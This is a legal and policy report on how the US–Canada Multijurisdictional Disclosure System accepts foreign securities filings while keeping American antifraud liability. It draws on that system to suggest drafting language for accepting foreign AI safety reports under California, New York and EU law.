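# Accepting foreign disclosure documents while keeping domestic liability for false statements: the US–Canada securities system and AI safety reports

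## What the US–Canada system accepts and what it keeps

The Multijurisdictional Disclosure System (MJDS), in effect since 1 July 1991, lets companies from the United States or Canada raise money from investors in the other country using the disclosure documents they already write at home. A company that sells shares to the American public ordinarily has to give buyers a prospectus, which describes its business, finances and risks, and then file annual reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates these markets, writes detailed rules for both. An eligible Canadian company may skip most of those rules and file the prospectus and annual report it prepared for Canada's provincial and territorial securities commissions. The Canadian commissions are then the home regulators, because the company prepared the documents under their rules, and the SEC is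 the host regulator, which accepts them. The roles reverse when an American company sells shares in Canada.

Before 1991, a company that wanted to sell securities in both countries had to follow two sets of rules and go through two reviews. Canadian private issuers made 54 registered public offerings in the United States in 1989 and 1990, worth about $11.9 billion, according to Richard Breeden (1991), then the SEC's chairman, in *Opening Statement on Adoption of Rules, Forms and Schedules for Multijurisdictional Disclosure*. Breeden thought duplicate compliance costs might hurt American investors, because a company offering new shares to its existing shareholders, or offering to buy their shares, could avoid the American paperwork by excluding its American shareholders. The provincial regulators, who act together as the Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA), similarly describe the system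 in their *Companion Policy to National Instrument 71-101* as a joint initiative to reduce duplicative regulation.

The SEC started with Canada because it trusted Canadian rules. Breeden cited Canada's developed capital markets, strong regulatory tradition, and accounting and auditing standards, and called the system a form of "reciprocity based on quality of reporting and disclosure". He said the two countries' requirements differed in detail but shared the aim of giving investors enough information for an informed decision. So the SEC had compared the two countries' rules before it accepted any Canadian documents.

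### Three jobs, two countries

Any disclosure regime involves deciding what a company must disclose, checking the document, and punishing the company, or letting investors sue it, if the document is false. The SEC accepted Canadian companies' documents without promising to exempt the companies from punishment or lawsuits over false statements. This distinction is easy to miss because, within one country, the same regulator often has a role in all three tasks.

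The United States lets Canada decide, with exceptions, what Canadian companies must disclose. The company encloses its Canadian prospectus in a short SEC form, called a wrap-around form. The B.C. Securities Commission's *Guide for Use of the Multijurisdictional Disclosure System by Canadian Issuers* (2001) lists modest additions: warnings to investors about tax and about the difficulty of pursuing people and assets outside the United States, some exhibits, and, for most forms, the company's consent to receive American legal papers.

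The SEC was less willing to give up its accounting requirements. Breeden had little doubt about the quality of Canadian accounts, but buyers of shares compare companies by their earnings, and the same business could report different earnings under Canadian and American accounting principles. The SEC therefore required companies selling shares to add a reconciliation, which restates the Canadian figures on the American basis. Breeden wanted that requirement to expire after two years. It was still in the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017) a quarter of a century later, although the SEC now exempts foreign companies whose accounts follow the international standards as issued by the international accounting board. The manual also lists items the SEC added to annual reports under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, including certifications by senior officers and a report on internal financial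 controls. A host can evidently keep adding requirements to a document it has agreed to accept, and each addition reduces the saving.

Canadian regulators also do most of the checking. They review the prospectus, and the SEC generally doesn't unless its staff have reason to suspect a problem, so an American registration can take effect within three or four business days, according to Mondaq's *Leveraging The Multijurisdictional Disclosure System*, a guide for Canadian companies. SEC staff may still review the filings of MJDS companies like those of any other registrant, according to the agency's manual.

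The United States kept its power to punish false statements. SEC chairman Breeden said in opening remarks to the commission on 30 May 1991 that the criminal and civil antifraud protections of federal securities law would remain "fully applicable" to securities that Canadian companies sold, or investors traded, in the United States under the new system. His remarks were not law, but the SEC's new forms left the statutes behind those protections in place. Nobody on either side seems to have read the arrangement differently since. The B.C. Securities Commission told Canadian companies that they, their directors, their underwriters and their experts remained subject to American civil liability standards. The SEC's *Concept Release on Foreign Private Issuer Eligibility* (2025) says in a footnote that the MJDS "does not include deference on enforcement matters". This report calls the reserved power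 retained liability.

Keeping domestic liability for false statements is of little use to a host country that cannot get the evidence. The SEC had agreements with Canadian authorities to exchange investigative information, and Breeden said the system could not succeed unless that cooperation continued.

### Who may use it

Only Canadian companies can file their home documents with the SEC in this way, and they must qualify as "foreign private issuers" under SEC rules. A foreign company qualifies if US residents hold at most half of its voting shares. If they hold more, it still qualifies unless most of its executives or directors are US citizens or residents, more than half of its assets are in the United States, or it is run mainly from there.

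Form F-10 is for offerings of shares and most other securities. The company must have reported to Canadian regulators for at least 12 months and have a public float (the market value of the shares that outsiders hold) of at least $75 million. The SEC's original terms, set in 1991, were stricter and included three years of reporting. Form F-7 is for rights offerings, in which a company offers new shares to its existing shareholders. The company can be any size, but it needs 36 months of Canadian reporting and 12 months on a Canadian stock exchange, and it must treat American shareholders no worse than the rest. Form 40-F is the annual report, and a company that qualifies for Form F-10 can generally use it. It includes the Canadian annual information form, the audited accounts and management's discussion of them.

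The eligibility tests limit the system to companies with a record that Canadian regulators have had time to review. They also keep the number of companies using it small. The SEC counted 146 companies that filed on Form 40-F for fiscal year 2023, compared with 967 foreign companies that filed on Form 20-F, the ordinary annual report for foreign private issuers.

### Where the system stands in 2026

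The MJDS is 35 years old, and Canada is still the only jurisdiction in it, as the law firm Goodmans notes in *SEC Requests Comment on Foreign Private Issuer Definition*. Breeden hoped the MJDS would be a first step towards mutual recognition of the two countries' entire disclosure systems. In 2008 the SEC explored mutual recognition with the European Commission and Australia, and a wider version with Canada.

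In June 2025 the SEC asked for comments on who should count as a foreign private issuer. It had designed its concessions for companies that are seriously regulated at home and whose shares trade mainly there. By fiscal year 2023, almost 55% of the companies filing on Form 20-F had at least 99% of their share trading in the United States, and some came from places with few disclosure rules. The SEC's staff left MJDS companies out of that analysis because in 1991 the SEC had compared Canadian regulation with its own and found reliance on Canadian documents "fully adequate for the protection of U.S. investors". The SEC did not invite comments on changing the MJDS, but it asked whether the system would be a good model for arrangements with other countries. It noted the main drawback, which is that assessing foreign regimes one by one takes a long time.

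Canadian companies must be foreign private issuers to use the MJDS, so a narrower definition of that term could still push some of them out of the system by accident. The law firm Davies described this risk as "collateral damage" in its *Concept Release* (2025).

Little has changed since. The one relevant decision of 2026 favoured relying on home rules. In December 2025 Congress passed a law requiring directors and officers of many foreign companies to report their share dealings to the SEC. On 5 March 2026 the SEC exempted those who already report under Canada's own system (Loxley, 2026, *Canadian Foreign Private Issuers Remain Exempt From US Insider Reporting Requirements*). The exemption extends to several other jurisdictions, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and South Korea. In May the SEC proposed a series of reforms for American companies and left the treatment of foreign ones,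 including MJDS companies, "to be determined", in the words of Torys' *SEC delivers on promise of reforms* (2026). The SEC's regulatory agenda for the year gave October 2026 as the expected date for a proposal on foreign private issuers (Mondaq, *Client Update*). A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (23 November 2026) lists no such proposal among the disclosure, offering and shareholder reforms it covers, though an article about American public companies might well omit one.

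Some people have at times wanted to abolish the MJDS. Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Regulation of the International Securities and Derivatives Markets*, a practitioners' treatise, reports that a group within the New York State Bar Association opposed abolition because it would raise disclosure costs, bring back old obstacles to cross-border offerings, and give American investors less access to Canadian securities. Breeden gave the same reasons in 1991. They are reasons to accept foreign disclosure documents, and they apply whether or not the host country keeps its power to punish false statements.

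### Kinds of falsehood

"False statement" covers several things that the law treats differently. Suppose a Canadian gold-mining company files a prospectus in the United States.

A *misstatement* is an untrue statement. For example, a mining company states in its prospectus that its mine produced 200,000 ounces last year, when it produced 120,000. A *half-truth* is a true statement that misleads because of what the company left out. For example, the company reports that the province renewed the mine's water permit, but omits that a court suspended the permit a week later. A *pure omission* is silence on a whole subject. For example, the company is fighting a lawsuit over its dam, but mentions neither the dam nor any litigation in the prospectus.

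The difference between silence and a half-truth matters once a host country accepts a foreign document. The home regulator decides which subjects the company must cover, so silence on a subject may be lawful at home. With a half-truth, the company chose to speak and misled the reader. Form F-7 shows that the two countries can treat half-truths differently. The B.C. Securities Commission warned in 2001 that a company that omits material facts needed to keep its statements from being misleading may face statutory civil liability in the United States. The same omission from the Canadian rights offering circular gave no basis for statutory civil liability in Canada, so the liability that the United States kept did more than duplicate Canadian law.

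*Materiality* is the test of whether a fact matters enough to the reader for the law to punish a mistake about it. The false output figure would matter to nearly any buyer of the shares, unlike a wrong floor number for the head office. The two countries word the test differently. Under the SEC's rule, a matter is material if there is a substantial likelihood that "a reasonable investor would attach importance" to it in deciding whether to buy. Under Ontario's statute, as the B.C. commission quoted it, a fact was material if it would significantly affect the market price. An MJDS filing has to meet the American test. The difference is probably small in practice, because Ontario's courts and securities commission have both looked to American cases when deciding what is material.

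Liability standards also differ in the state of mind they require of whoever made the statement. *Scienter* is a guilty state of mind, meaning intent or recklessness. The finance director has it if she approves the 200,000-ounce figure with the mine's own log, showing 120,000, open on her desk. Under *strict liability*, state of mind is irrelevant, so the company owes investors compensation for the wrong figure even if a contractor's faulty scale caused the error and everyone at the company believed the number. Negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, lies between the two. American securities law uses more than one of these standards, depending on the document and on who is suing, so a drafter told that "the host keeps liability" also needs to know which kind.

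### The counterpart in AI

Legislators have begun to require comparable documents from companies that build the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier models. Here, *safety report* means any account these companies give of a model's dangerous capabilities, testing and safeguards, whatever name the law uses. Two American states and the European Union have the main laws.

| Law | What the developer writes | Who receives it | Can the public read it? |
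|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A frontier AI framework (its protocol for assessing and managing catastrophic risk) and a report with each new frontier model | The developer posts both on its own website; the state's Office of Emergency Services gets separate summaries of risks from models in internal use | Yes, apart from redactions that the law permits; the internal-use summaries are confidential |
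| New York's RAISE Act, effective January 2027 | Documents on the Californian pattern | The developer posts them on its website; an office within the state's Department of Financial Services gets incident reports | Yes, again with redactions |
| The EU AI Act with its Code of Practice; duties for these models began in August 2025 | A safety and security framework and a report on each model that poses "systemic risk" | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | Mostly no; developers publish summaries where these help to assess or reduce the risk |

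The model report in the European entry comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary text that developers can sign and then rely on to show that they comply with the Act. The Act itself requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks and to keep documentation.

A developer that offers one model in California, New York and the European Union may therefore have to describe the same dangers to three authorities under three sets of rules, much as Canadian companies once had to satisfy both Canadian and US securities regulators. If one authority accepted a safety report written for another, the developer would avoid some of this work. Could an authority do this and still punish lies in the report?

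The US–Canada Multijurisdictional Disclosure System (MJDS) suggests that a regulator can, in principle, accept a foreign disclosure document and keep its own liability for false statements, since the SEC has done so since 1991. But AI laws differ from securities law in who checks the document, who can read it, and how materiality is defined. When the SEC doesn't review a Canadian prospectus, a Canadian regulator normally has. Nobody in California has to approve a developer's report before it goes online, so if a European authority left the checking to California, often no one would do it. Investors in both countries can read an MJDS prospectus, but Californians can't read the full model reports held by the EU's AI Office, so they would lose a public document if their state accepted the European one in its place. Materiality in securities law depends on what matters to an investor deciding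 whether to buy, and the drafters of an AI rule would have to specify whose decision counts.

A more basic objection to retained liability is that acceptance would then save developers little work. If a developer faces penalties under the host's law, its lawyers will check the report against that law and add anything whose omission the host might later call misleading, effectively producing a second document. Supporters can answer that a company that tells the truth does not need a second document to avoid a charge of lying, and that a host with no power to punish false statements would have to trust foreign claims about dangerous technology.

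The MJDS filing counts are some evidence for the supporters' view. The number of companies on Form 40-F rose and fell between 2003 and 2023 with no clear trend, so American liability has not caused a mass departure from the system. But a Canadian company that left the MJDS and registered in the ordinary way would still face American antifraud law. It could avoid that law only by staying out of the American market, and the filing counts leave out companies that did so. How much retained liability burdens those who accept it depends on its terms, starting with what the host declares when it accepts the foreign document.

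## Accepting the foreign document without waiving liability

The SEC accepts Canadian documents through the instructions for its forms. A Canadian company selling shares in the United States uses the SEC's *Form F-10*. The form's instructions replace Regulation C, the American rules on how a company prepares and lays out a prospectus, with the Canadian rules on that subject. The SEC's other rules under the Securities Act of 1933, the main statute on sales of new securities, still apply unless the form specifically excludes them.

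The drafters listed what the SEC was giving up and kept everything else by default, so they didn't need to list each kind of liability they wanted to preserve. They also waived only the SEC's own prospectus rules, while investors' main rights to sue over a false prospectus come from statutes that Congress passed. The instructions to the SEC's *Form 40-F*, for annual reports, likewise waive thirteen rules, one of them only in part, and leave the rest in force.

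The word "deemed" can cause trouble in this kind of drafting, but both forms use it narrowly, in provisions that do not treat a filing's contents as true. The SEC deems a registration to be on the proper form if it raises no objection before the registration takes effect. It deems a company that files Forms 40-F and 6-K (the form for announcements between annual reports) to have satisfied Regulation 13A, its rules on periodic reporting.

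The SEC kept one general duty about content, Rule 408, which requires a company to add any further material information needed to stop the required statements from misleading. A Canadian company can therefore follow every Canadian rule and still have to disclose more to American readers. Cleary Gottlieb also warn that companies may need to update some annual-report disclosures in a later prospectus even where no American rule literally requires it, because the updates may count as signs of complete and accurate disclosure. This gives some support to the critics of retained liability, because the host's liability rules in effect bring back some of the content requirements it waived.

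The SEC also accepts only documents that Canadian law requires. A company that relies on a Canadian exemption from preparing a prospectus can't use Form F-10. A company that uses the form to sell shares only in the United States must still prepare the prospectus and file it in Canada as if it were selling there too. These conditions stop a company from presenting a document as Canadian when no regulator's rules actually govern it. An AI regulator that copied them would have to decide whether the European Union's detailed model report qualifies, since it comes from a voluntary code, and what happens when a developer stops following the code.

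### Inside the wrap-around form

The Form F-10 filing of the gold-mining company from the previous section consists mostly of its whole Canadian prospectus. The company may cut a few passages meant only for Canadians, including the certificates that it and its underwriters sign for Canadian buyers. In place of those certificates, the chief executive, the chief financial officer, the chief accounting officer, a majority of the directors and a representative in the United States must sign the American filing.

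Above those signatures, the company certifies only that it has reasonable grounds to believe it meets the requirements for using the form, not that the prospectus is true. The signatures matter because American law makes the signers legally responsible for the document. One authorized officer signs the annual report form, but the chief executive and the chief financial officer must each certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission.

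The company must print several warnings in bold type on the front cover of its prospectus. It must tell buyers that it followed its home country's disclosure requirements, which differ from American ones. It must also state that the SEC has neither approved the securities nor "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. Buyers therefore can't treat the SEC's acceptance of the document as an endorsement. The company must also warn that it may be difficult to pursue people and assets abroad. This warning would be pointless if the SEC's acceptance had removed those people's liability under American securities law.

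Suppose an engineer certified the mine's gold reserves for the Canadian prospectus. She must give written consent that refers specifically to the US filing. The SEC doesn't treat her consent to the Canadian document as enough, because the US filing exposes her to US law as well.

AI safety reports involve similar experts. Developers hire outside evaluators to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and SB 53 requires large developers to summarize how extensively they used such evaluators. If a host country demanded fresh consent from each evaluator named in a foreign report, some would refuse or charge more, and developers might respond by leaving names out. Without a consent requirement, an evaluator could face liability in a country where it never agreed to publish anything. A drafter could reasonably limit the requirement to evaluators whose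 findings the developer quotes or summarizes.

The company must also describe any promise to cover its directors' legal liabilities, and state that in the SEC's opinion such a promise is unenforceable for liabilities under the Securities Act. When the SEC adopted the system, it explained in the Federal Register of 1 July 1991 that it required this disclosure because Canadian law did not. Apart from the accounting reconciliation, most of what the SEC adds to a Canadian prospectus concerns who is legally responsible for it and how to reach them, and little concerns the company's business.

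The additions take fairly little time to prepare. The SEC puts the average paperwork burden at about 30 hours for Form F-10 and 108 hours for Form 40-F, which carries the officers' certifications and the other items added since 2002. These averages don't show how much time lawyers spend checking the Canadian text against American liability law, which is the burden critics have in mind.

### Why filing matters

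Until the mining company files in Washington, its prospectus is a statement to Canadian buyers under Canadian law. When it files, the company makes the same statement to the SEC and to American buyers, in a fixed text, dated and signed by particular people. An American prosecutor therefore doesn't have to argue that a document posted in Toronto was addressed to people in the United States.

The company's liability also depends on whether it *files* a document or only *furnishes* it. It files its annual report on Form 40-F and furnishes its other Canadian announcements on Form 6-K. According to the SEC's 1991 explanation in the Federal Register, antifraud law covers both, but only the documents on Form 40-F carry additional liability to investors under section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. A host can therefore apply its fraud law without requiring filing, and reserve the heavier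 liability for the most important documents. An AI regulator might ask developers to file the main safety report and furnish routine updates.

Accepting a web link instead of the document itself would be looser than the SEC's approach, which allows companies to refer to other documents only under tight conditions. If a Form 40-F refers to information that the SEC doesn't already have, the company must attach it. In a Form F-10 prospectus, the company must identify the exact place in the earlier document and generally may not refer to a document that refers in turn to a third.

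These rules would solve a problem with AI reports, which developers usually publish on their own websites and can revise at any time. Suppose a developer links to its European report and, after an accident, changes "we found no evidence of this capability" to "we found limited evidence". The host would have to prove what the page said on the day the model was released. California's SB 53 already relies on website publication, and it bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk whether or not the developer filed them anywhere. Liability can exist without filing, but it is harder to enforce. A host that prefers links could at least require a dated copy of the full text and of each revision.

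### Punishing a lie and punishing a breach

Canadian regulators also accept American documents under the system, and they were more explicit about liability when they agreed to do so. Their companion policy, which the B.C. Securities Commission published in 1998 as *The Multijurisdictional Disclosure System*, has a clause headed "Liability Unaffected", under which the system "does not change the liability provisions" of Canadian securities legislation. The regulators also keep their powers to halt a sale, stop trading and refuse to clear a prospectus. With some exceptions, an American company need not follow Canadian rules on the form and content of a prospectus, but it still owes Canadian buyers "full, true and plain disclosure" of all material facts.

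A companion policy is guidance on how regulators read and apply a rule. Such guidance is probably enough in Canada, where the securities statutes still apply except where the rule specifically displaces them. A new AI law would have no settled practice behind it, so its drafters would do better to put the clause in the law itself.

The Canadian regulators added a provision that the SEC's form lacks. A company using the system must comply in full with American requirements, and if it violates one, the regulators may, depending on the circumstances, treat it as having violated the equivalent Canadian requirement. This liability is separate from liability for false statements. Suppose European rules require developers to test a finished model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and two developers skip the test. One reports that it ran the test, and the other reports that it did not. A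 host that punishes only false statements can act against the first developer but not the second, even though both broke the European rule.

To punish the second developer, the host must enforce the foreign standard as if it were its own. Its officials then have to interpret foreign law and might read it differently from the authority that wrote it, and the developer may face two penalties for one lapse. But a host that accepts foreign reports and enforces only truthfulness sets no minimum for what developers must do, and an honest developer could tell it very little.

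As a middle course, the host can make compliance with the foreign rules a condition of acceptance, so that a developer that breaks them must instead file a report under the host's ordinary rules. Form F-10 works roughly this way. The company must prepare the prospectus according to Canadian requirements and be up to date with its Canadian reporting duties when it files. The host still has to decide whether the developer met the foreign rules, but any penalty it imposes is for breaking its own law.

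### California's rule on federal incident reports

SB 53 has its own acceptance rule, in section 22757.13, subdivisions (h) to (j). The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), from an online archive of AI laws. The rule covers *critical safety incidents*, such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury. A developer must normally report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

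The office may by regulation designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to California's incident reporting requirements. The federal reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and their purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that wants to use the alternative declares its intent to the office. California then deems it "in compliance with this section" to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it fails to meet that standard, it violates California law. This lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the designation, which it must do if the federal rule no longer qualifies.

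California thus chose to punish developers for breaching the other government's standard, with some surprising results. The office may designate a guidance document that would ordinarily bind nobody, but once a developer declares that it will follow the guidance, failing to do so breaks state law. The federal rule also need not require anyone to report to California, so the state could end up enforcing a duty to send reports that it never sees. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, which could omit incidents that developers reported only to Washington.

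The rule also applies only to incident reports, not to the frontier AI framework or the report on each new model. It covers only federal standards, so the office could not designate the European Union's.

Another provision of SB 53 may do more for a developer with a European report. A developer meets the relevant content requirement if it publishes the required information "as part of a larger document", such as a system card (the technical account that developers commonly release with a model). The provision does not exclude documents written for a foreign authority, so a developer could publish its European report on its website and use it to satisfy both laws, provided it contains every item California requires. California waives none of its content rules here, so how much work this saves depends on how much of the required information is the same under both laws.

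The EU AI Act also has an acceptance provision, but it applies to the bodies that assess AI systems. Article 39 lets the Union make agreements under which assessment bodies in other countries can do the work of European ones. These bodies check some of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as certain biometric ones, against European requirements. The Union would then be relying on foreign examiners while keeping its own rules on content, whereas the SEC generally relies on Canada for both the rules and the review.

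### How a loose clause becomes a defence

Suppose a state, to spare developers duplicate work, enacts this sentence: "A developer that has submitted a safety report under the law of a designated country is deemed to comply with this Act." The same Act bans false statements in safety reports. A developer then submits a report to the authority in a designated country, stating that its outside experts found the model no help in making biological weapons, although two of them had found it a great deal of help.

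When the state's attorney general brings a case, the developer's lawyers can argue that the Act deems their client compliant because it submitted the report. Since the ban on false statements is part of the Act, they can say the client is deemed to have complied with that too. They can add that courts often interpret ambiguous penalties in the defendant's favour.

The attorney general can answer that the legislature can't have meant to permit lying. She can also argue that a false report does not count as a report "under" the foreign law, which presumably requires the truth. A good drafter would not leave her to rely on either argument, because the second would require the judge to decide whether the foreign law requires accuracy on this point and whether it excuses honest mistakes. If the foreign authority read the report and took no action, the developer will present this as proof that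 it complied. The attorney general may well win, but she could spend a year litigating the meaning of "deemed" before any expert testifies.

California avoided this problem by deeming a developer that meets the federal standard to be in compliance with "this section", which covers incident reports. The ban on misleading statements is in the section before it, so deemed compliance doesn't affect the ban. If the legislature had written "this chapter", a developer could have argued that deemed compliance covered the ban too.

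A safer clause for foreign safety reports might read:

> A developer satisfies section 4 (contents of safety reports) by filing with the Office a complete copy of a safety report prepared in compliance with a designated foreign law. This section does not limit liability for a false or misleading statement. Acceptance of a report by the Office or by a foreign authority is not a finding that the report is accurate.

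The first sentence limits the benefit to one numbered duty. The last sentence serves the same purpose as the SEC's cover warning and stops a developer from using a regulator's silence as evidence that its report was true.

### Other arrangements that keep antifraud law

The SEC has written an express reservation of this kind where the risk of confusion was greater. Form F-10 also covers exchange offers, in which a company bids for another by offering its own shares. For these bids the SEC waived several American takeover rules, including most of section 14(d) of the Securities Exchange Act. The next subsection, 14(e), bans fraud in takeover bids. The form's instructions therefore state that the transaction is not exempt from the antifraud provisions, and list those provisions by number. The SEC included no such list for ordinary share sales, presumably because it had waived only rules about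 preparing the prospectus for those sales.

The SEC also accepts some foreign compliance from dealers in security-based swaps, which are contracts whose value depends on particular shares or loans. Under Rule 3a71-6, a foreign dealer can satisfy certain American requirements by complying with comparable rules at home, once the SEC has approved the foreign regime. The SEC calls this *substituted compliance*. The rule makes business-conduct requirements eligible but expressly excludes the antifraud provisions, so dealers must still comply with those directly. This may be a closer model than Form F-10 for someone drafting a rule on AI safety reports, because the sentence that allows substituted compliance also states the exception.

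The SEC's 2008 arrangement with Australia is less useful because it concerned the supervision of firms rather than companies' disclosure documents. According to Cleary Gottlieb, it allowed stock exchanges and brokers to operate in both countries without separate regulation in certain respects. A similar agreement with Canada stalled after the financial crisis and the departure of the SEC chairman who supported it.

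The SEC has also considered accepting documents without choosing a trusted country first. *The Multijurisdictional Disclosure System and Other Cross-Border Offerings* (Bloomenthal and Wolff, 1992) describes a 1991 SEC proposal to let companies from any country use home-country documents for some offers to their American shareholders. The SEC eventually adopted exemptions, effective in 2000, for certain offers where Americans own 10% or less of the securities. An AI regulator could similarly accept any country's report for a model with few local users. However, the number of users is a much weaker guide to risk than the share of American owners is to American investors' losses, because a model can do serious harm in a place where hardly anyone uses it.

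### Fixed or moving references

A country that accepts documents written to foreign rules has to say which version of the rules it means. The SEC requires companies to follow Canadian requirements as Canadian regulators currently interpret and apply them, so when Canada changes a requirement, the documents reaching American investors change too. Canada made a large change in 2011, when it moved its public companies from Canadian accounting principles to the international standards, which meant they no longer had to reconcile their financial statements to American accounting principles.

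The SEC had leverage over Canadian rules before it agreed to accept Canadian documents. In 1990 Canadian regulators had no specific disclosure requirements for the circulars that companies send to shareholders voting on a merger. They then required the circulars to disclose as much as a prospectus, and the SEC agreed to accept them, as it reported in the Federal Register. During the negotiations, Canada also adopted several other rules that brought its system closer to the American one. A host regulator loses some of this leverage once its acceptance is in force.

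A reference to the foreign rules as they stood on a given date protects the host if those rules are later weakened. It also removes most of the benefit, because once the foreign authority updated its rules, a developer would have to write one report to the new version and another to the old. AI rules are likely to change often, since the models and the methods for testing them do. California has a sensible compromise for federal incident rules. The office designates a standard that passes an equivalence test and must revoke the designation if the standard stops passing. This works only if someone monitors the standard for changes. State drafters may have another reason to involve an official, because some American courts object when a legislature adopts another government's future rules in advance and so hands over its lawmaking power.

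A foreign authority can also weaken its rules for individual companies by granting exemptions. The SEC anticipated this for takeover bids. If Canadian authorities exempt a bid from Canadian requirements, and the bid doesn't meet the American rules that would otherwise apply, the company must comply with the American provisions that the SEC had waived. Anyone drafting rules for AI safety reports should include a similar provision. Otherwise, a foreign authority that excused a developer from testing for biological risks would also excuse it in the host country.

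### Ending acceptance

The SEC tests a company's eligibility when it files, and a company that later ceases to qualify may keep using a registration that has already taken effect. SB 53's incident rule has no transition period for when the designation of a federal standard is revoked. Suppose the designated standard allows 20 days for a report, and the office revokes the designation on day 18, after California's own 15-day limit has passed. A developer that has not yet reported may now be late, even though it was compliant the day before. A drafter can prevent this by making revocation apply only to later reports or incidents. The law should also preserve liability for false statements made before the revocation.

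### When the foreign report is confidential

The MJDS offers almost no guidance on secret documents. The SEC's forms call mainly for material that the company made public in Canada, had to make public there, or sent to its shareholders. Developers normally give their full European model reports only to the AI Office. If California accepted such a report without receiving a copy, nobody there would have read the developer's statements, so it would be hard to identify anyone in the state who had been misled by a false one.

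The host could accept only the published summary. Its residents could then read everything it had accepted, but the host could not tell whether the summary's omissions were misleading without seeing the full report. It could ask the foreign authority for a copy when it suspected a problem, but its enforcement would then depend on another government's cooperation.

The better course is to require the developer itself to file the full report in confidence and publish a redacted version. The European confidentiality rules mainly restrict the officials who receive a report, so a developer would usually be free to give its own document to another regulator. California's existing channel for confidential summaries of internal-use risks would be suitable. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff who need to know, and the summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

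The host would need to decide what developers may redact. SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or American national security, or to comply with federal or state law, but not to comply with foreign law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and its justification, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years. If the host received the unredacted report, its investigators could compare it with the public version and charge the developer over a lie in either. But the host would then hold a copy of a document that may describe how to misuse a dangerous model, and a small state office may not be able to protect it as well as the developer can.

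## What a false statement in an accepted Canadian filing can cost

American law on false statements in securities filings comes mainly from two statutes. The Securities Act of 1933 applies to the gold-mining company's prospectus on Form F-10. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers later trading in the shares and the company's ongoing reports, including its annual report on Form 40-F.

Using the MJDS does not reduce a company's liability under these laws, according to two law firms' guides for Canadian companies, Osler's *Raising Capital in the United States* (2020) and Torys' *Raising Capital in the United States Under the Multijurisdictional Disclosure System* (2017). State antifraud laws and Canadian law also apply, so one false sentence can expose a company to three sets of claims.

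The company also cannot contract out of this liability. Section 14 of the Securities Act voids any term that binds a buyer to waive the Act's protections, so a prospectus clause limiting American buyers to Canadian remedies would not bar a claim under the Act.

| Provision | Who can be liable | Who can bring the case | State of mind | Main defences | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities Act, section 11: registration statements | The company, signers, directors, underwriters, and consenting experts for their own parts | Buyers of the registered securities | Irrelevant for the company; negligence for the others, who must prove their care | Due diligence (not for the company); the buyer knew; something else caused the loss | Damages, up to the offering price |
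| Securities Act, section 12(a)(2): prospectuses and sales talk | Whoever offers or sells the security | The person who bought from that seller | Negligence; the seller must prove care | Reasonable care; the buyer knew; something else caused the loss | Money back with interest, or damages if the buyer has sold |
| Securities Act, section 17(a): fraud in offers and sales | Anyone | The SEC; the Justice Department if the violation is wilful; most courts allow no private suits | Scienter for schemes to defraud; negligence is enough for the rest | No special defence | Court orders, penalties, surrender of profits; fines and prison |
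| Exchange Act, section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5: fraud in any purchase or sale | Whoever makes the false statement or carries out the scheme | Investors who bought or sold; the SEC; the Justice Department | Scienter | No special defence | Damages for investors; the government's remedies as for section 17(a) |
| Exchange Act, section 18: filed reports | Whoever makes the statement or causes it | Investors who relied on it and traded at a price it affected | The defendant must prove innocence | Good faith and no knowledge of the falsehood | Damages for the loss that reliance caused |
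| Exchange Act, section 20(a): control | Anyone who controls a violator | Whoever can sue the violator, including the SEC | Depends on the underlying violation | Good faith, and no part in inducing the violation | The same as for the violator, jointly |
| Sarbanes-Oxley certificates on Form 40-F | The chief executive and chief financial officer | The SEC (section 302); the Justice Department (section 906) | Section 302 certificates speak to the officer's knowledge; section 906 requires a knowing or wilful falsehood | Honest belief | SEC sanctions; up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or 20 years and $5 million if wilful |

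### Section 11 and a $70 million claim

Section 11 is the harshest of these provisions for the company. It covers the whole American filing, called the registration statement, which includes the prospectus. *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, the section's text in the U.S. Code, lets a buyer sue if, when the filing took effect, it contained an untrue statement of a material fact, misled by leaving one out, or omitted a material fact that the company was "required" to state. The word "required" causes difficulty when Canadian rules decide what the company must cover.

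The buyer doesn't have to prove that the company knew of the falsehood. She has to prove that she relied on it only if she bought after the company published an earnings statement covering at least the 12 months after the filing took effect. Even then, she doesn't have to prove that she read the filing. Osler explains that underwriters (the banks that sell the new shares to the public) commonly make the company promise to publish such an earnings statement.

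Here is an invented example. The mining company sells 10 million shares at $20 each on Form F-10, with the false output figure in its prospectus. The company corrects the figure, and the shares are worth $13 when the buyers sue. If they all still hold their shares, the most they can claim is:

($20 − $13) × 10,000,000 = $70 million

Several rules in the statute change that figure. A buyer who sold at $15 before the lawsuit claims $5 a share. One who sells at $16 during the lawsuit claims $4. One who sells at $10 during the lawsuit still claims $7, because a sale after the suit begins can only reduce damages. Someone who paid $24 on the stock exchange is treated as having paid $20, the offering price, so she also claims $7.

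The defendants can then try to show that something else caused part of the loss. If they prove that $3 of the $7 fall came from a drop in the price of gold, the claim shrinks to $40 million. They bear the burden of proof, so if nobody can tell the two causes apart, the buyers can claim the full amount.

Section 11 claims are harder for investors who bought on the exchange. In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a section 11 plaintiff must show that her shares were issued under the registration statement she says was misleading. A company that uses Form F-10 usually has older, identical shares already trading. People who bought from the underwriters can trace their shares, but many who bought later can't. The actual claim may therefore fall well below $70 million if the first buyers sold before the correction.

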